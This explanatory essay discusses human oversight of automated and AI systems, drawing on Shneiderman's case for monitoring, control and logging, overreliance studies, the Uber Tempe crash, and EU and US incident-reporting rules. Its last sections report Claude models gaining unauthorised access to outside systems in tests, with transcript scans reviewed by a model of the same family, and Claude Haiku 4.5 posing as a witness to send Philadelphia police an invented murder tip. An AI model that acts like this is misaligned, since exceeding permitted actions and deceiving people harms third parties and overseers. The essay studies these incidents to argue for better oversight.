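Explaining an AI model's answers doesn't necessarily help clinicians either. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and others, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. Some of the highlights were on parts of the image unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning. The clinicians were not treating these patients, but the experiment isolated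 the effect of the explanation, which the hospital study couldn't do.

Software developers usually have a better way to detect errors, because they can run the code. In the 2025 Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. When asked about their frustrations, 66% cited AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-written code took more time. Trust in the tools' accuracy had fallen since the previous year, but the share of respondents who used them or planned to had risen from 76% to 84%.

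The respondents were volunteers and not the same people each year, and the tools have improved a lot since then. Still, the answers fit the pattern of people relying on a system they don't fully trust. A developer can accept a doubtful suggestion, test it and discard it if it fails, losing a few minutes. The survey had no question about whether developers would trust the tool more if they knew why it had failed.

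## Shneiderman's case for human responsibility, monitoring and records

Nobody can honestly explain a failure without evidence of what the system did. Investigators know how often MCAS pushed down the nose of the Lion Air jet because the aircraft carried a flight recorder. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long argued that other automated systems should keep similar records. He made this case in 2007 in a two-page opinion column for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The column is mainly about who is responsible for automation, with little about how operators come to trust it.

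### The argument of 2007

Shneiderman first warns that although some automated systems fail harmlessly, failures in vital equipment can cause financial losses, property damage or deaths. He attributes failures to design errors, software bugs, designers' mistaken assumptions, unexpected human actions and interference from other computer systems.

Shneiderman argues that designers who call a system "autonomous" may assume it is highly reliable, and so give operators less feedback, make it harder for them to intervene and fail to record what the system does. Yet the people who design, build and operate the system are "legally liable and financially accountable" for it. Contracts may limit their liability, but he advises them to plan and operate carefully anyway. He concludes that designers should provide monitoring, control and logging.

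The argument also requires the premise that people who are responsible for an outcome should have the means to foresee and prevent it. Shneiderman states this in a 2021 article for *Issues in Science and Technology*, where he writes that people must be able to anticipate what automation will do because they, not the machines, are responsible.

The step about the word "autonomous" is the least certain. Shneiderman writes only that some designers "might" reason this way, and he cites no evidence that they do. There is some evidence that names mislead users. In a survey that Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2020, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". For each of four other product names, about a third of drivers or fewer thought so. But this finding may not apply to designers, who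 know far more about a system than drivers who have only heard its name.

His main example of a mistaken assumption is the car airbag. He cites estimates that airbags in their early years saved 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States, but may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. By these estimates, airbags saved between 30 and 100 people for each child they killed, but a parent with a child in the front seat still had reason to distrust them. Once the pattern was clear, developers improved the design and let drivers change the settings when a child sat in front.

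An airbag inflates in a fraction of a second, too fast for a driver to monitor and stop it. The remedy came from studying many crashes and from giving drivers a choice in advance.

Shneiderman also predicts that controlling such dangers will increase trust and allow wider use of automation, but he reports no experiment. In his account, trust rises because systems become safer, not because someone explains their failures. He never claims that unexplained errors erode trust, so the column isn't evidence that they do. It does help explain why errors go unexplained, since an operator who asks what went wrong may get only a guess when the system keeps no records.

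### What the three tools do

Monitoring tools show operators what a system is doing now. Battery power and location are easy to show, but more complex activity may need elaborate visual displays, like those based on the agent transparency model. Control tools let operators intervene, for example by shutting the system down, revising its schedule or giving it a new goal. Shneiderman adds that operators need to understand the consequences before they intervene.

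After a system has run, maintainers can use its logs to trace the cause of a single malfunction, and developers can compare logs from hundreds of operations to find ways to improve the next version. Shneiderman's example is the flight data recorder. Investigators read it after a crash, and many airlines also analyse data from routine flights, which can reveal problems such as crews often descending too fast towards a particular runway.

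Pilots don't consult the flight recorder in flight, however. A log helps an operator only if someone analyses it and either fixes the problem or tells her what they found. An AI model's log also shows less about causes than a flight recorder does. It can show which web pages the model opened and what it wrote, but the reasons the model gave may not be the real causes of its actions.

### Watching less as trust grows

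Shneiderman writes that new systems and new versions often require monitoring, but that "as trust increases, monitoring can decrease". This is sensible if trust follows reliability. Suppose an operator needs one minute to check an answer, and a missed error causes three hours of extra work. If the system errs once in 100 answers, skipping a check adds 1.8 minutes of work on average, so she should check. If it errs once in 1,000, skipping a check adds about 11 seconds on average, so she should usually skip it. When a missed error could kill someone, she may have to keep checking even a very reliable system.

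But people also relax their monitoring of systems that have not proved reliable. In the 1993 flight-simulation experiment, participants relied too much even on automation that was wrong almost half the time. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a position they could have checked against another instrument.

An organisation can make the same mistake. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was at the wheel to take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

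The car recorded enough data for investigators to explain the failure in detail. Its software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. A camera had also been filming the drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. If they had reviewed them more often, they could have discovered before the crash that drivers weren't watching the road.

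An operator who stops checking altogether also can't tell when to start again. Suppose a system gives 200 answers a day, and an update raises its error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. If she checks one answer in 50, she will take about five days on average to catch an error, by which time the system will have made about 50. If she checks one in ten, she will take about a day, and the system will have made about ten.

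Shneiderman's remark is therefore safer if "trust" means evidence of reliability rather than a feeling of confidence. Even then, operators should keep making spot checks, and make them more often after an update or when the system gets a new kind of task. His own mention of new versions supports this. Developers update current AI models often, which leaves little time for monitoring to decrease.

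### High automation with high control

Since 2020, Shneiderman has developed these ideas into a programme he calls human-centered AI. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that a design can have a lot of both. Researchers had often placed systems on a single scale between the two, so that more of one meant less of the other.

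| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| **Little human control** | Clock, music box | Airbag, pacemaker |

A digital camera can set the focus and exposure by itself, but the user still decides what to photograph. Shneiderman notes that more advanced cameras give users more control. His framework also includes airbags and pacemakers because they must act faster than a person can.

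The two dimensions aren't fully independent. A photographer who uses autofocus gives up control of the focus, at least until she takes it back, so that she can pay more attention to the picture. The scheme shows that designers don't always face a trade-off between them, but it can't show whether operators of a particular system have enough control or use it well.

Most of Shneiderman's recommendations concern organisations rather than user interfaces. Software teams should test their systems and keep audit trails, including "the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot". Managers should report all failures and near misses. Outside bodies, such as government agencies, accounting firms and insurers, should check the results. His model for independent oversight is the National Transportation Safety Board, whose recommendations industries take seriously. He likes the idea of a National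 Algorithms Safety Board, but thinks improving existing agencies' ability to investigate failures is more realistic.

Outside investigators can see patterns that an operator cannot. For example, a parent whose airbag hurt a child in a minor crash knew of only one failure, and somebody had to collect many such cases before anyone could say which crashes were dangerous.

### Explanations built in beforehand

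Shneiderman supports explanations of AI decisions, partly so that people can challenge unfair decisions, but he would rather make most explanations unnecessary. In the 2021 article, he favours "explanations built in, rather than added on", meaning controls and displays that let users see what will happen before they commit to an action.

One of his examples is a mortgage application. In the usual design, an applicant fills in a form, and the system rejects her and gives her a short reason. In his alternative, she moves sliders for the size of the loan, her income and her savings, and sees at once whether she would qualify. She can learn that borrowing a little less would be enough, which may not be clear from the short reason.

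This design suits an applicant who wants to know how to get a different answer, but the loan officer needs to know whether the system's answer is right. Although the sliders show how the answer changes with the inputs, a bad rule can respond as smoothly as a good one. The officer might notice something absurd, such as a higher income making a loan less likely, but he would have to try the right combination of inputs and know enough to recognise the problem. The experiment with bar graphs of a program's calculations suggests the same limit, since the graphs didn't help students reject bad advice.

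Designers also can't build in an explanation of a failure they haven't foreseen. If they had known that airbags would kill children in low-speed crashes, they would presumably have changed the airbags. Built-in displays can reduce the number of errors that surprise an operator, but she will still need a log to explain the rest.

### Objections to human control

Shneiderman's longest-running dispute is with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, whom he debated publicly in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would know a user's interests and take the initiative. She argued that computers were becoming more complex and their users less expert, so people would have to delegate. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control, and he still regards designs that begin with machine autonomy as dangerous. He cites the 737 MAX crashes and fatal self-driving car accidents among the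 consequences.

AI agents now do more, which has strengthened Maes's side of the argument. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 stored transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

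A person who spent one second on each of the 481 million transcripts would need about 67 years of full-time work. People can't monitor agents directly on that scale, but the logs let the company find the fourth incident months after it happened. The search also depended on a model from the same family as those under investigation. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of misbehaviour as wrong may both commit it and miss it in a log. People can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the model didn't flag.

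Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more basic objection. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Requiring it can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. Green wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The evidence on overreliance supports him. Shneiderman can reply that he also asks for better interfaces and independent oversight, but he would still need to test whether a given interface lets the person in charge catch errors.

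The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has a related worry, that human operators can be blamed for failures largely outside their control. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone and was partly at fault, but Uber had designed her job and neglected to supervise it.

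Shneiderman's principle doesn't require this result, because he holds designers and software developers responsible alongside operators. But he doesn't say how to divide responsibility among them. Logs can help, as when investigators used Uber's neglected recordings of its drivers to assess the company's supervision. Logs can also make a fair division harder if their owner releases only the parts that show the operator's mistakes.

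Liability may discourage the openness Shneiderman wants. A company that expects to pay for every failure has a reason to record less and report slowly. American aviation deals with this by keeping safety reporting partly separate from blame. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. Courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Shneiderman recommends both the reporting system and the Board as models, but the protections that encourage cooperation with them are harder to reconcile with his emphasis on liability.

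Shneiderman answers the objection that regulation slows innovation by arguing that safety and efficiency rules for cars led to a great deal of innovation, and that drug regulation was essential to the pharmaceutical industry's success. These examples show that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but not that any particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the European Union demands too much of high-risk AI systems and that its recent changes only postpone the problem.

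### Duties to record, explain and report

The EU's AI Act, the law she criticises, includes duties that closely resemble Shneiderman's three tools. They apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 13 requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, which amounts to explaining its limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it.

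None of these three articles applies yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that in 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is August 2028. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, also concerns "transparency", but mainly in the sense of telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

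Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it probably has little practical force before December 2027.

Europeans already have a narrower right under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court said that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. Shneiderman's sliders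 provide much the same information.

American states have concentrated on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours.

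| Duty | Who receives the information | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 12: logs** | Suppliers and users of the system; authorities on request | No |
| **AI Act, Article 13: instructions** | Organisations that use the system | No |
| **AI Act, Article 14: oversight** | Operators | No |
| **AI Act, Article 86: explanation** | People affected by a decision | Doubtful |
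| **AI Act, Article 55: serious incidents with the most capable general models** | EU and national authorities | Yes |
| **EU data protection law: explanation** | People subject to automated decisions | Yes |
| **SB 53: critical incidents** | California | Yes |
| **RAISE Act: critical incidents** | New York | From January 2027 |

Operators don't get an explanation of an incident just because it was reported to a regulator. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, so a nurse who uses a model may never learn that it was involved in an incident. She may still benefit if the report leads the developer to fix the model. But in the meantime she won't know which of its answers to doubt, and her trust can change only through the model's later performance. The duties the EU has postponed include those most likely to help her, in Articles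 13 and 14.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A disclosure in October 2026 shows how little these reporting rules cover. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", though the page contained no description of the killer.

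Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The police also objected to an AI system posing as a person with information about a murder. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator wasted time on it.

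The delay was 81 days, and for 72 of them Anthropic didn't know about the tip. The company took nine more days to tell the police. Nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit, though the incident almost certainly falls outside both laws, which cover deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Both limits start when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that seldom reads its logs could report very late without breaking either rule.

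The police website also had a record of the tip, and Fortune reports that officers found it after Anthropic told them. The department had no reason to look earlier, and only the company could have connected the tip with an AI model. This is a good argument for requiring developers to notify the people affected as well as a regulator.

The White House demanded something close to this on the day of the disclosure. Anthropic had also told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a federal task force told AI companies that disclosing incidents immediately was "not optional". The task force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, but it named no penalties.

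Anthropic gave a partial explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms. Nothing in them therefore ruled out using the police form, but this doesn't explain why the model pretended to be a witness. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

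The case is poor evidence about trust, because nobody measured how much the police trusted Anthropic before or after the disclosure. The police complained about both the false tip and the late report, and they might have been just as angry if the report had been prompt. A prompt report would still have been more useful, because if the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those 81 days looking for a witness who didn't exist.
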